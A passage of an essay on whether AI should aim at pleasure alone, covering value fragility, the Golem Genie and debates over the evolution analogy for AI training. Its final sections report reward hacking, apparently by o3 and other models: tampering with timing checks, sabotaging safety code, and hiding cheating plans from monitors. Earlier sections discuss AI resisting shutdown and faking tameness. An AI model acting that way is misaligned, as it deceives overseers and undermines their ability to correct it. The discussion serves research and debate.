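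Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004. In the new version, machines would keep learning what human happiness is, and people's agreement would confirm that the machines had got it right. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine could manufacture things that it counted as people agreeing.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argued that people can't adequately describe their values by any set of rules, so machines should learn them statistically. He also proposed that a machine should judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it could not succeed just by changing people until they approved of what it had done. He hoped that people would use intelligent machines to make scientific discoveries rather than pursue "a hedonistic dead end".

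### Discovery in a pill

Some people doubt that scientific discovery has value apart from the joy it brings. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulated the joy of discovery to replace actual discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real scientific work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said he would then make sure never to take them, and each was surprised by the other's attitude.

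Yudkowsky's refusal doesn't depend on how he would feel after taking such a pill. He also says he would not enter a convincing simulated world even if he could then forget it was simulated. It would disturb him if people fell in love with simulated characters who had no minds, even if those people never found out. And he cares whether people reach a happy future by their own efforts or because something more powerful secretly arranged it. A superintelligent machine might be able to secretly arrange such a future, and a hedonist would not object as long as everyone was just as happy.

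He concludes that he has many terminal values, including art, science, love and freedom, and that none reduces to another. If he is right about what he values, he is a counterexample to the claim that everyone wants only happiness, though Stock might still say he is wrong to want these other things.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why he expects people to have many values. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so nobody could have planned to increase it. People feel no instinctive horror at condoms, and their brains don't check whether sex could lead to a child before letting them enjoy it. Like Tooby and Cosmides, he thinks selection gave people many separate desires instead. He took the word "godshatter" from a novel by Vernor Vinge, in which a dying, godlike intelligence leaves fragments of itself in a man's mind.

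This does not prove that people have several ultimate aims, because selection could have made them pursue many things through one feeling, as in Rayo and Becker's model of happiness. Better evidence is that people sometimes choose the less pleasant option.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years to ask you for a set of consistent moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you have none, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told.

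They assume the genie has two properties. The first is superpower, the ability to reshape the world by methods that nobody expected. The second is literalness, which means it follows precise rules without the common sense that people use to interpret them. They think a superintelligent machine might have both, and that its behaviour would then depend on exactly how its designers had defined "pleasure".

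| Pleasure defined as | What the machine might do | Would there be pleasure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiles, as in Hibbard's first proposal | Make tiny smiling faces | No |
| A "gloss" that the brain adds to sensations | Make everything people feel as pleasant as possible, or change them so that they love lying still | Yes |
| A reward signal | Make trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's signal up as far as it will go | Perhaps not |
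| The most pleasant experience possible | Make as many minimal minds as it can, each repeating that experience | Yes |

On the account of Berridge and his colleague Wayne Aldridge, the taste of sugar becomes pleasant only when certain small regions of the brain add further activity, or a "gloss", to it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine could use drugs, surgery or microscopic devices to add as much of this gloss as possible to everything people feel. It could also add the gloss to just one sensation that is easy to provide, such as that of lying on the ground.

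Other simple goals are no better. A machine built to minimise human suffering could do so by painlessly killing everyone. A machine built to satisfy people's desires could not satisfy them all, because many conflict, as when two people want to win the same race. It might satisfy more desires by altering everyone to want only to lie on the ground. These cases suggest that the danger comes from pursuing any simple goal with enormous power, rather than from hedonism in particular.

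### Why the genie's worlds repel people

Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of worlds like these that "pleasure is not the only thing we value". Some of the worlds in the table don't support that inference. A galaxy of molecular faces contains no pleasure, so a hedonist would dislike it as much as anyone. The minds with high reward signals may not enjoy anything, since Berridge found that wanting can increase without liking. These examples show that it is hard to tell a machine what pleasure is, which a hedonist can accept.

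The worlds that do contain pleasure are better tests, but people may dislike them for other reasons. In one, the machine operates on people without their consent. In another, it uses all available resources, presumably including our bodies. A hedonist can say that we are reacting to the thought of being assaulted or killed.

To avoid this, we can imagine the machine leaving the earth alone and filling a distant, lifeless galaxy with tiny blissful minds. Many pluralists would probably think this better than leaving the galaxy empty, since they count pleasure as one good among others. A more useful comparison is with a galaxy of people who have friends, make discoveries and feel slightly less pleasure in total. Someone who prefers the second galaxy would give up some pleasure for something else. If the totals were equal, her choice would be weaker evidence that she values anything besides pleasure,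 because of the freebie problem that affected Rowland's experiment.

The dislike seems to be common. Very few of the students in Inglis's survey wanted every sentient being connected to a source of constant pleasure, even though she didn't suggest that anyone would be killed or forced.

Muehlhauser and Helm also describe an experiment that casts doubt on how well people know what they value. Researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They then sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. If people can be so wrong about a choice they made a few seconds ago, their reaction to an imaginary galaxy is fairly weak evidence of what they value.

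Muehlhauser and Helm rely more on research showing that several processes in the brain assign value. One favours actions that worked before, while another compares the likely results of different actions. This research supports their claim that human values would be difficult to write down, but it doesn't show that people have several ultimate aims, since the processes might all serve the same aim.

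*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that agents with all the complexity of human values could still create a simple future. Suppose a woman values each unit of friendship or knowledge at 1 point, up to ten units of each, and each unit of pleasure at half a point, with no limit. If she has resources for 20 units, she will use them all for friendship and knowledge. If she has resources for a million, she will use all but 20 for pleasure, so her future would look almost exactly like a hedonist's even though she is a pluralist.

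### Fitness without anyone to enjoy it

The behaviour of a machine built to maximise fitness would also depend on how its designers defined fitness. If they told it to make as many copies of a woman's genes as possible, it might grow her cells in vats. Laboratories around the world have already done something a little like this with cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American who died of cancer in 1951. There are now far more copies of most of her genes than there were in her lifetime, but hardly anyone would say that this gave her what she wanted from life.

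The designers could exclude the vats by counting only descendants who have descendants of their own. But the machine could still alter people to do nothing except breed, and someone who thinks reproduction is the only good in itself would have to approve of this.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that natural selection might lead to a similar result without anyone building such a machine. He imagines a time when minds can run as computer programs. A program can copy itself much faster than people can raise children, so selection among these minds could be very fast.

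Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. In the first, hard work drives out everything enjoyable. People may have evolved to make jokes, dance, create art and hold long conversations partly because doing these things well shows potential partners and allies that they are healthy and clever. If minds found ways to prove their abilities with less effort, those that stopped having fun could work more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the only minds left might be workers doing repetitive tasks without a break.

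In the second scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the most efficient systems are collections of these programs and none of them is conscious. Bostrom imagines an advanced society that contains structures more intelligent and intricate than anything alive today, but nobody whose welfare matters.

*Technology will destroy human nature* gives two examples of selection removing what is no longer useful. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus into test tubes that contained everything it needed to copy itself. The material no longer had to infect anything, and shorter versions copied themselves faster, so after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220. Similarly, fish that live in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years.

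Eyes are useless in the dark and take energy to grow, but nobody knows whether consciousness uses extra resources or comes with any mind that can plan and learn well enough. If every such mind is conscious, Bostrom's second future is impossible, but his first is still possible.

Bostrom presents these futures as possible but does not predict them. He thinks preventing them might require a "singleton", an authority powerful enough to set rules for the whole world. It could, for instance, tax efficient but joyless minds and support the others. Hanson has a very different concern, that modern cultures face too little selection, but both think people's current values may not last if selection is left to itself.

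Hedonists and pluralists can agree that Bostrom's second future would be worthless, since it contains no pleasure, friendship or understanding. But anyone who judges worth only by survival and reproduction has to call it a success. Sidgwick had asked whether a life full of misery would be worth preserving. Bostrom's example is even harder for this view, because it contains no one for whom life could be worth anything.

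### Leaving out one good

AI theorists often say that human values are complex and fragile. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, defines complexity as high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of it. A short program can print a million zeros, but usually no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses.

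Complexity in this sense is different from pluralism. Pleasure might be the only good and still take a very long program to describe exactly, and a pluralist might believe in just two goods, each easy to describe.

Fragility is the claim that leaving out even a small part of our values could lead to a future most people would find unacceptable, just as dialling a phone number with one wrong digit does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that any future that human values don't shape in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, a machine that inherited all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience for ever. A machine without our concern for consciousness might make discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy.

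Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that these are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong. Leaving out consciousness seems a much bigger mistake than giving it a little too much weight. Including a wrong value may also do far more harm than giving too much weight to a right one.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out a mathematical version of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world, but resources are limited and the machine's goal includes only some of those features. The machine can always get more of the features in its goal by using resources that support an omitted one. If it continues long enough, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which this makes the person worse off without limit.

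How much value is lost depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a machine can divide 100 units between pleasure and knowledge, but its designers specify only pleasure as its goal.

| Total value | 50 units of each | 100 of pleasure, 0 of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure plus knowledge | 100 | 100 |
| The sum of their square roots | 14.1 | 10 |
| Pleasure times knowledge | 2,500 | 0 |

In the first case, one good can fully replace the other, so the mistake loses no value. In the second, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the mistake loses almost a third of the value. In the third, neither good is worth anything without the other, so the mistake loses all of it. Yudkowsky's view that scientific discovery must be both real and enjoyed is close to the third case.

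In this example, misjudging a good's importance does much less damage than forgetting it. If the machine in the second case includes both goods but counts pleasure double, it will produce 80 units of pleasure and 20 of knowledge. Their true value is 13.4, about 5% below the best possible.

Carlsmith gives a further reason to expect fragility, which is that two standards can agree about all the cases people usually meet and disagree about more extreme ones. Smiles are a decent guide to happiness among people who can't manufacture faces, for example, but would be no guide to it in a galaxy that a machine had designed to contain as many smiles as possible. Carlsmith says this is not a conclusive argument that a machine's values must be exactly right, because someone would have to show when and why the two standards disagree.

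Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the results improve if people can revise the machine's goal as they see what it does. But a machine as single-minded as the Golem Genie might not let them.

None of this shows whether knowledge is good in itself. The model assumes that the person values several things, then calculates how much the person loses when some are left out. A hedonist would say that the designers who mentioned only pleasure had left nothing out.

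### Whether an intelligent machine would be so literal

Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI at Wells College in New York State, thought that machines like the Golem Genie were impossible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he points out that we would question the sanity of anyone who proposed to make everybody happy by altering their brains and keeping them in bottles. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it makes the same proposal.

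Loosemore's main argument is that the machine would contradict itself. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its probability estimates contain errors and that it has to cut its reasoning short to save time. Its programmers would tell it that a design error had led it to a conclusion they never intended. To carry on, he says, it would have to treat its reasoning as infallible while knowing that it was not. He expects that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

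But the machine could reason correctly, know exactly what its programmers intended, and still have no goal that depends on their intentions. Similarly, a couple who use condoms can know why selection favoured sexual pleasure and see no reason to stop using them. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that the machine *is* its code, so nobody hands it the code to look over and correct. So if it replied "I don't care", as Loosemore imagines, it would not be contradicting itself.

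The objection is stronger for machines that try to do what people want but misunderstand it. Today's language models, for instance, usually interpret "happy" as people intend, so this kind of misunderstanding seems less likely now than it did in 2012. But in a comment on *Magical Categories*, Rob Bensinger argues that a machine might be intelligent enough to design better machines before it can understand human values, and could then pass the wrong goals on to them.

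Loosemore also suggests building machines that balance a large number of weak constraints, none of which settles the matter alone, instead of calculating which action best achieves a stated goal. He thinks human minds work this way, and notes that there are about seven billion of them, while nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the other kind. A machine that balances constraints would be less likely to sacrifice everything for one badly defined goal. But people have sometimes done terrible things for a single cause, so a mind of this kind is not always safe.

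Yudkowsky had warned that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore reasonably asks why it would do this without asking them, if it was supposed to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky's example is about a machine with the goal of getting as much approval as possible, which is different from a rule that forbids the machine to act without permission. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that such rules would hold, because a powerful machine might treat them as obstacles and find a way round.

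### Accepting a universe full of pleasure

Some utilitarians don't find the genie's blissful worlds repellent. Carlsmith says that several of his friends endorse futures in which people have the best possible experiences without any contact with reality, or repeat them endlessly, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. Yudkowsky would consider such a future almost worthless. Carlsmith observes that if his friends would still want it after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are no better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips.

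So people's reactions to these worlds don't all support the same conclusion, and a hedonist who accepts the most extreme consequence of her view is at least consistent. But if she dismisses other people's dislike of that consequence as a product of evolution, she faces Kahane's objection about pain.

A hedonist who built such a machine would have to tell it what pleasure is. Carlsmith asks what would stop hedonists from splitting into groups with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, each of which might think a universe built around another group's conception nearly worthless. Crisp thinks that all pleasures share a feeling, while Feldman thinks that pleasure is an attitude, and this disagreement is already large enough to cause such a split. A machine that followed Crisp's definition might fill the galaxy with that feeling and, in Feldman's view, produce no pleasure.

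## Whether human indifference to fitness tells us how AI will turn out, 2022 to the present

Even if hedonists agreed on what pleasure is, they would still have to get a machine to pursue it. Programmers train today's most capable AI systems rather than writing goals into them. Each system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The network attempts a task, another program scores the attempt, and a procedure called gradient descent changes every number slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough repetitions, the network scores well. But nobody chose the individual numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what the system will try to do in a new situation.

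Natural selection also produced minds without anyone writing goals into them, so some AI theorists treat human beings as a precedent. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Selection shaped human beings by one criterion, how well they passed on their genes.
2. Human beings came to want other things instead.
3. Developers also shape AI systems by an outer criterion, such as a score.
4. So AI systems may come to want things that their developers did not intend.

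Most critics accept that people want food, sex and children rather than fitness. They mainly dispute whether natural selection resembles AI training closely enough to tell us anything, and whether the argument can establish how AI will turn out rather than only how it may.

### Condoms, ice cream and sucralose

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses Yudkowsky's example of condoms and adds that our ape ancestors could not have eaten or had sex for the sake of fitness, because they could not understand the idea. People can understand it now, but they still don't do either for that reason.

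Soares expects something similar with AI. He predicts that a system will at some point master subjects far from anything in its training, much as people reached the moon although selection never favoured anyone for building rockets. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn" and expects that the system's good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same accurate ways of thinking, since logic and arithmetic work everywhere. Nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the aims its makers intended, he thinks, because it can plan well whatever its aims are.

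Soares imagines a company that trains a system in video games to let certain characters remove it from the game. This works well, and the company decides alignment is easy. Later the system becomes able to plan in the real world and works out that it will achieve less if somebody switches it off. Soares thinks the system will then stop following its trained habit.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky imagines aliens who know that human taste buds came to favour foods rich in energy. They might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and they would hardly think of ice cream. (Somebody later made the bear fat dish and described it in *And it was surprisingly good*.)

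Sucralose is a better example than ice cream, which does at least contain energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that liking sweet things usually led our ancestors to energy, but people eventually found sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to find its own equivalent of sucralose. It might learn to like something that at first comes with serving people, then find a way to get it without serving anyone.

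They conclude that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers trained it. This is a much stronger claim than the "may" in the argument above. One species whose desires diverged from fitness shows that such divergence is possible, but not how often it would occur in minds trained deliberately.

### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk and psychology, disputed the first premise in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target that selection aims at. Some bacteria, for example, make a poison and its antidote. They do well among bacteria that lack the antidote. Once those have died out, making the two chemicals wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that make neither. Selection favoured fitness throughout only in the sense that whichever bacteria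 spread best at the time became more common.

By contrast, throughout the training of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, its developers rewarded it for winning. They never switched to rewarding it for losing, however often it won. So if people were never consistently trained towards anything, we can learn little from their indifference to fitness about a system whose developers train it towards one thing from the start.

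Sotala is probably right about selection, but the argument requires only that drives which used to have one effect now have another, not that selection had a single target. Fear of death and concern for others are very old, but for most of history they could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how diseases worked. In the twentieth century they led people to eradicate smallpox, which would have been hard to predict from anything people had done before.

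Sotala replies that ancient people would have understood this and welcomed it. A tribal warrior might despise office work, but he would recognise the wish for respect behind it. If an AI's drives carried over to new conditions the way ours have, its makers might be quite happy with the result. He accepts that a trained system's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but denies that human history shows it will shift catastrophically.

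The warrior can recognise our motives because he shares them. Someone who had bred humans purely to spread their genes would be less pleased to see them use contraception. Whether AI developers will be more like the warrior or the breeder depends on which drives training produces, and we can't learn that from human history.

### Eight billion successes

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts that few people aim at fitness but denies that anything went wrong. There are about eight billion people, and he estimates that humans, measured by copies of their genes, have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to have found traces of other clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant.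 He compares Soares to an engineer who criticises one part of a machine without noticing how well the whole works.

Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not the largest total number of genes, and that the two can conflict. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 animals carry a gene, and each animal reproduces alone and would normally leave one surviving offspring. The gene gives each carrier an extra 0.1 offspring on average, but carriers also damage the environment, which reduces every animal's offspring by 0.2 times the share of carriers. At the start, carriers leave 1.0 offspring each and the others 0.9, so the next generation has 500 carriers and 450 others. The gene has become more common although the population has shrunk. Once every animal carries it, each leaves 0.9 offspring, and the population falls by a tenth every generation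 until it dies out.

Cannell replies that groups ruined by such a gene would lose out to other groups, and that humans are a success on any sensible measure. The first reply is doubtful, because selection between groups is usually much weaker than selection within them. The second is more convincing, because our species has not failed so far, whatever the right measure is.

But Soares would expect humans to score well on fitness until a sharp left turn, and birth rates have already fallen a long way. Cannell accepts that his comparison is less reassuring if one AI system suddenly takes over, which he likens to a single medieval person conquering the world by magic. The human population can grow even if many people have no interest in children, because others do, whereas a single ruler's indifference would matter much more.

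Some people say that they do care about passing on their genes. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, questions some of these claims. A man who tries to have as many children as possible may do so because he enjoys beating the competition, and if children without DNA became common, he might compete over those instead. The page concedes that a handful of people may really care about their genes a little, but argues that this is not good news, because it would not be good to have AI systems that cared about human beings only a little.

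### Generations and lifetimes

Genes don't store what a person learns. The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so selection couldn't set each connection individually. It could only affect how brains learn and what people find rewarding, and experience then shaped the connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every number in a neural network directly.

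Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to answer critics who say that the company's work will destroy the world. They think that AI training has more in common with learning within one life than with evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably think so too. They say that this kind of learning does produce the values it is meant to teach.

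Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), uses the same difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on substantial knowledge, it accumulated, and abilities that had long hardly changed grew rapidly. AI developers never had this problem, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model directly rather than millions of small ones that each start from nothing. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a second leap of the same kind.

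This is a good objection to using human history as evidence for a sudden leap. It is weaker against Soares's other claim, that a system can become more capable without having good aims, because that could also happen gradually. An AI system that kept learning on its own after its developers finished testing it might still acquire abilities nobody had checked.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that selection could not have pointed human motives directly at fitness, whereas AI models learn early in their development what people mean by "helpful" and "honest". A system can know what honesty is without caring about it, just as people can know about fitness without caring about it. But it is easier to train a system to care about a concept it already has, and selection had no such concept to build on.

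Learning within a lifetime also produces surprises. Medieval Christians grew up with a ban on lending at interest, and many merchants technically obeyed it by hiding the interest in a fee or an exchange rate.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the analogy with evolution, and a comment on it suggests comparing the brain's reward system to the score developers use to train an AI, and a person's values to the AI's aims. If minds came to want whatever trained them, people would ultimately want reward, which is close to what motivational hedonists say. But people turn down the experience machine and choose jobs they expect to enjoy less. So learning within a lifetime also seems to produce minds that want something other than the signal that trained them. People want friends, truth and their children's welfare, among other things, and few of us regard that as a disaster. On this comparison,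 an AI's aims may well be unintended, but there is less reason to expect them to be utterly strange.

### Dogs, tigers and cats

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding would be a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought that people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least within the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly ones ran the breeding programme carefully, it might keep working far beyond that range before it broke down. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar comparison in reply to the book.

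Defenders of the original analogy answer that breeders can select only for what they notice. Tigers are bright orange, but deer have trouble seeing them because deer can't tell orange from green. If deer had bred tigers to be invisible, they would have been satisfied with the result, although any human could see that the breeding had failed. Developers may likewise select for good behaviour in their tests and get a system that differs from what they wanted in ways the tests don't cover. Breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, even though they started with a familiar animal and knew what they wanted.

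Critics of this reply say that training gives developers far more control than breeding does, since they can show a network billions of examples of what to do, while nobody could breed a dog to speak English. There is also evidence that networks tend to learn fairly simple rules that fit their examples, rather than the countless strange rules that would fit equally well. That makes bizarre results less likely, but it doesn't guarantee good ones, because the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the one the developers had in mind.

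Dogs suggest how AI might turn out. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and a border collie without sheep will often try to herd children. It has no interest in whether the farmer makes a profit. Breeding, like natural selection, produces animals that act on particular drives, not on the breeder's purpose. The results are usually easy to live with, but that is less reassuring the more powerful the animal is.

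Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) also relies on domestication, but it answers a different argument. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks claimed that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, because they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Since selection usually favours selfish creatures, he expected AI systems to become selfish and power-hungry.

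Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these conditions, but so does dog breeding, and many breeds are meek because breeders stop aggressive animals from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. People decide which AI systems to copy, release or discard, so AI systems are still domesticated in this sense. They could still be dangerous, since an army could select for deadliness, as some breeders have done with fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

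A clever system might pretend to be tame until its developers had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it was already selfish, which is what Hendrycks needed to explain. This reply rebuts Hendrycks's argument but not Soares's, because Soares thinks that a system with almost any aim would have a reason to avoid being switched off or changed. Boudry and Friederich mention this possibility but do not address it in their paper.

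### Whether the argument proves too much

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks the book's reasoning would also apply to our descendants, because selection and culture will change them in ways we can't predict. If unpredictable change makes powerful beings likely to want nothing of value and to kill anyone weaker, we should fear the people of the distant future as much as AI. He considers this conclusion absurd, though he has his own worries about where cultures are drifting.

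Some people told Hanson that AI differs from our descendants because it will change faster. He replied that culture changes quickly too, and that he doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable. A better answer may be that our descendants will start from brains much like ours. Even people in cultures with very different customs feel hunger, affection and shame. AI systems learn from human writing, so they may start closer to us than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, but nobody has shown that they start as close as our grandchildren will.

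Hanson also suspects that we can learn something about what a mind will want from its training. In a comment on his essay, Falk Lieder argues that people's taste for ice cream and sucralose was predictable. Any creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect that it has found something useful, and these will check only a few features, such as sweetness. We should therefore expect anything new with the same features to fool them. Erich Grunewald replies that this works for sucralose but would hardly have let anyone predict poetry, chess or monasteries. If both are right, developers could foresee and guard against some failures but would have to expect others that nobody had thought of.

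Barnett and colleagues object most forcefully that the book's theory cannot be tested. The theory's defenders count a model's bad behavior as a sign of strange drives, but say that a model that behaves well has learned to act nicely because training rewarded it for that. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone. Most such cookies are harmless, so the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence.

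Soares had tried to answer this objection in a 2022 footnote. He said in advance that he would not count it as good news if a model answered moral questions as well as it answered other questions. Chimpanzees learn from people more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but that doesn't mean a cleverer chimpanzee would be more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up hunger once it understood fitness. He could imagine changing his mind if scientists came to understand intelligence much better, or perhaps if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn. But he could not say exactly which levels, and he admitted that sceptics were likely to remain sceptical until it was too late.

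To his credit, he admits this, but it makes the prediction about superintelligence very hard to check. The weaker claim, that training can produce aims its designers didn't intend, is easier to test, and researchers can now test it directly on AI systems. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this point with an analogy. Knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people helps a little in guessing about the next war, but it would be silly to estimate the casualties of a current war that way when there are reports from the battlefield.

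### Layers of stand-ins

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller account of what selection produced. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. Animals that spat out bitter berries left more descendants than those that swallowed them and were poisoned. The bitter taste makes an animal reject a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls the taste a "vicarious selector" because it stands in for selection.

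Such stand-ins can mislead, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, and selection added others that partly correct them. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and imagination lets it picture the pain and avoid the bush. People also rely on learned associations, beliefs and social norms, which help them anticipate later consequences. Heylighen says that these layers work side by side on different problems, and that the organism never adds them up into a single measure of value. When they conflict, something like a discussion takes place in the brain.

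If Heylighen is right, human motives reduce to neither happiness nor fitness. Fitness explains why the layers exist, but none of them has to represent it, and pleasure is not a common scale for comparing everything else. A hedonist can object that Heylighen sorts feelings into positive (pleasure, beauty and happiness) and negative (pain, disgust and anger). Perhaps this is such a scale, as in Rayo and Becker's model, where a person compares everything by how happy it makes her. Heylighen describes a different design but offers no experiment that would distinguish the two.

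He then argues that AI systems lack all this. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does not have to keep itself alive, and if the electricity fails, it stops. People select such systems for usefulness, not for surviving and reproducing on their own. Heylighen therefore sees no reason for them to want to dominate anyone. He is more worried that they will be too eager to please and will encourage users who have lost touch with reality.

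Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, far too many to examine, and real life offers many more possibilities. An intelligent being must therefore ignore nearly all of them, and Heylighen thinks it needs values to judge what is relevant. Language models learn values from human writing, along with their knowledge. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "wrong".

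Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen. Chess programs pursue nothing but winning, and they beat every human player by using shortcuts to recognise promising positions, without examining every possible sequence of moves. Heylighen can answer that such shortcuts work only for chess, and that a general intelligence needs something broader. But this shows at most that it needs some way of judging what is relevant to its goal, which need not be the way humans do it.

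His claim about usefulness is also too hasty. Developers now train many models on tasks such as programming, using automated scores to measure success. This selects for whatever raises the score, which is not always useful to anyone.

### Models that pursue the score

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The behaviour is old, but it became much easier to observe as models began to work through long tasks on their own. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes did this. When o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Developers and outside testers have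 continued to report similar behaviour in 2026.

These reports support the reply to Loosemore that a machine can know what people intend without aiming at it. They also count against Heylighen's confidence that learning from human writing will make a machine behave well by default.

The comparison with evolution fits these cases less well. People don't pursue reproductive fitness, the criterion that shaped them, but a model that tampers with a test seems to pursue the score it was trained on. If so, the fault lies in the score, and developers got what they trained for. But METR saw this behaviour in tests whose results did not feed back into the model's training, so the model may simply have kept a habit that training had rewarded, as people have kept a taste for sugar. To find out which is true, researchers would need to know what the model does when such a habit no longer raises its score.

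Yudkowsky and Soares cite cheating on programming tasks by an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as part of their evidence that AI systems have strange drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list, which also includes flattery and blackmail, is typical of human beings rather than of aliens. This is a fair objection to the word "strange", but it does less to answer the worry about unintended aims, because a system with ordinary human vices could still do a great deal of harm. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that even apparent deception by an AI serves no selfish goal, because the system has no interests of its own. Even if that is true, the deception can still mislead people.

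An experiment published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supports both sides. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. This is the kind of unpredicted side effect that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have associated cheating with being bad, as people tend to, and a few sentences of instruction weakened that association.

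Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and correcting such problems, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. Developers can do this only if the problems stay visible. In March 2025 OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tasks during training and often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning beforehand. When the researchers penalised it heavily for writing such plans, it kept cheating, but the plans no longer appeared in its reasoning.

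## What AI theorists and developers aim at instead of a single value

Developers who could make a system pursue exactly the aim they gave it would still have to choose that aim. Dale and Saad sort the candidates by how developers would specify them. Developers could state the aim in moral terms, as a hedonist would by telling a machine to maximise pleasure. They could tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, without specifying which. Or they could define the aim by people's psychology or by the result of a procedure such as a vote. Since 2004, the best-known alternatives to a single value have relied on what people want or would want in better circumstances.

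### What Fred would want

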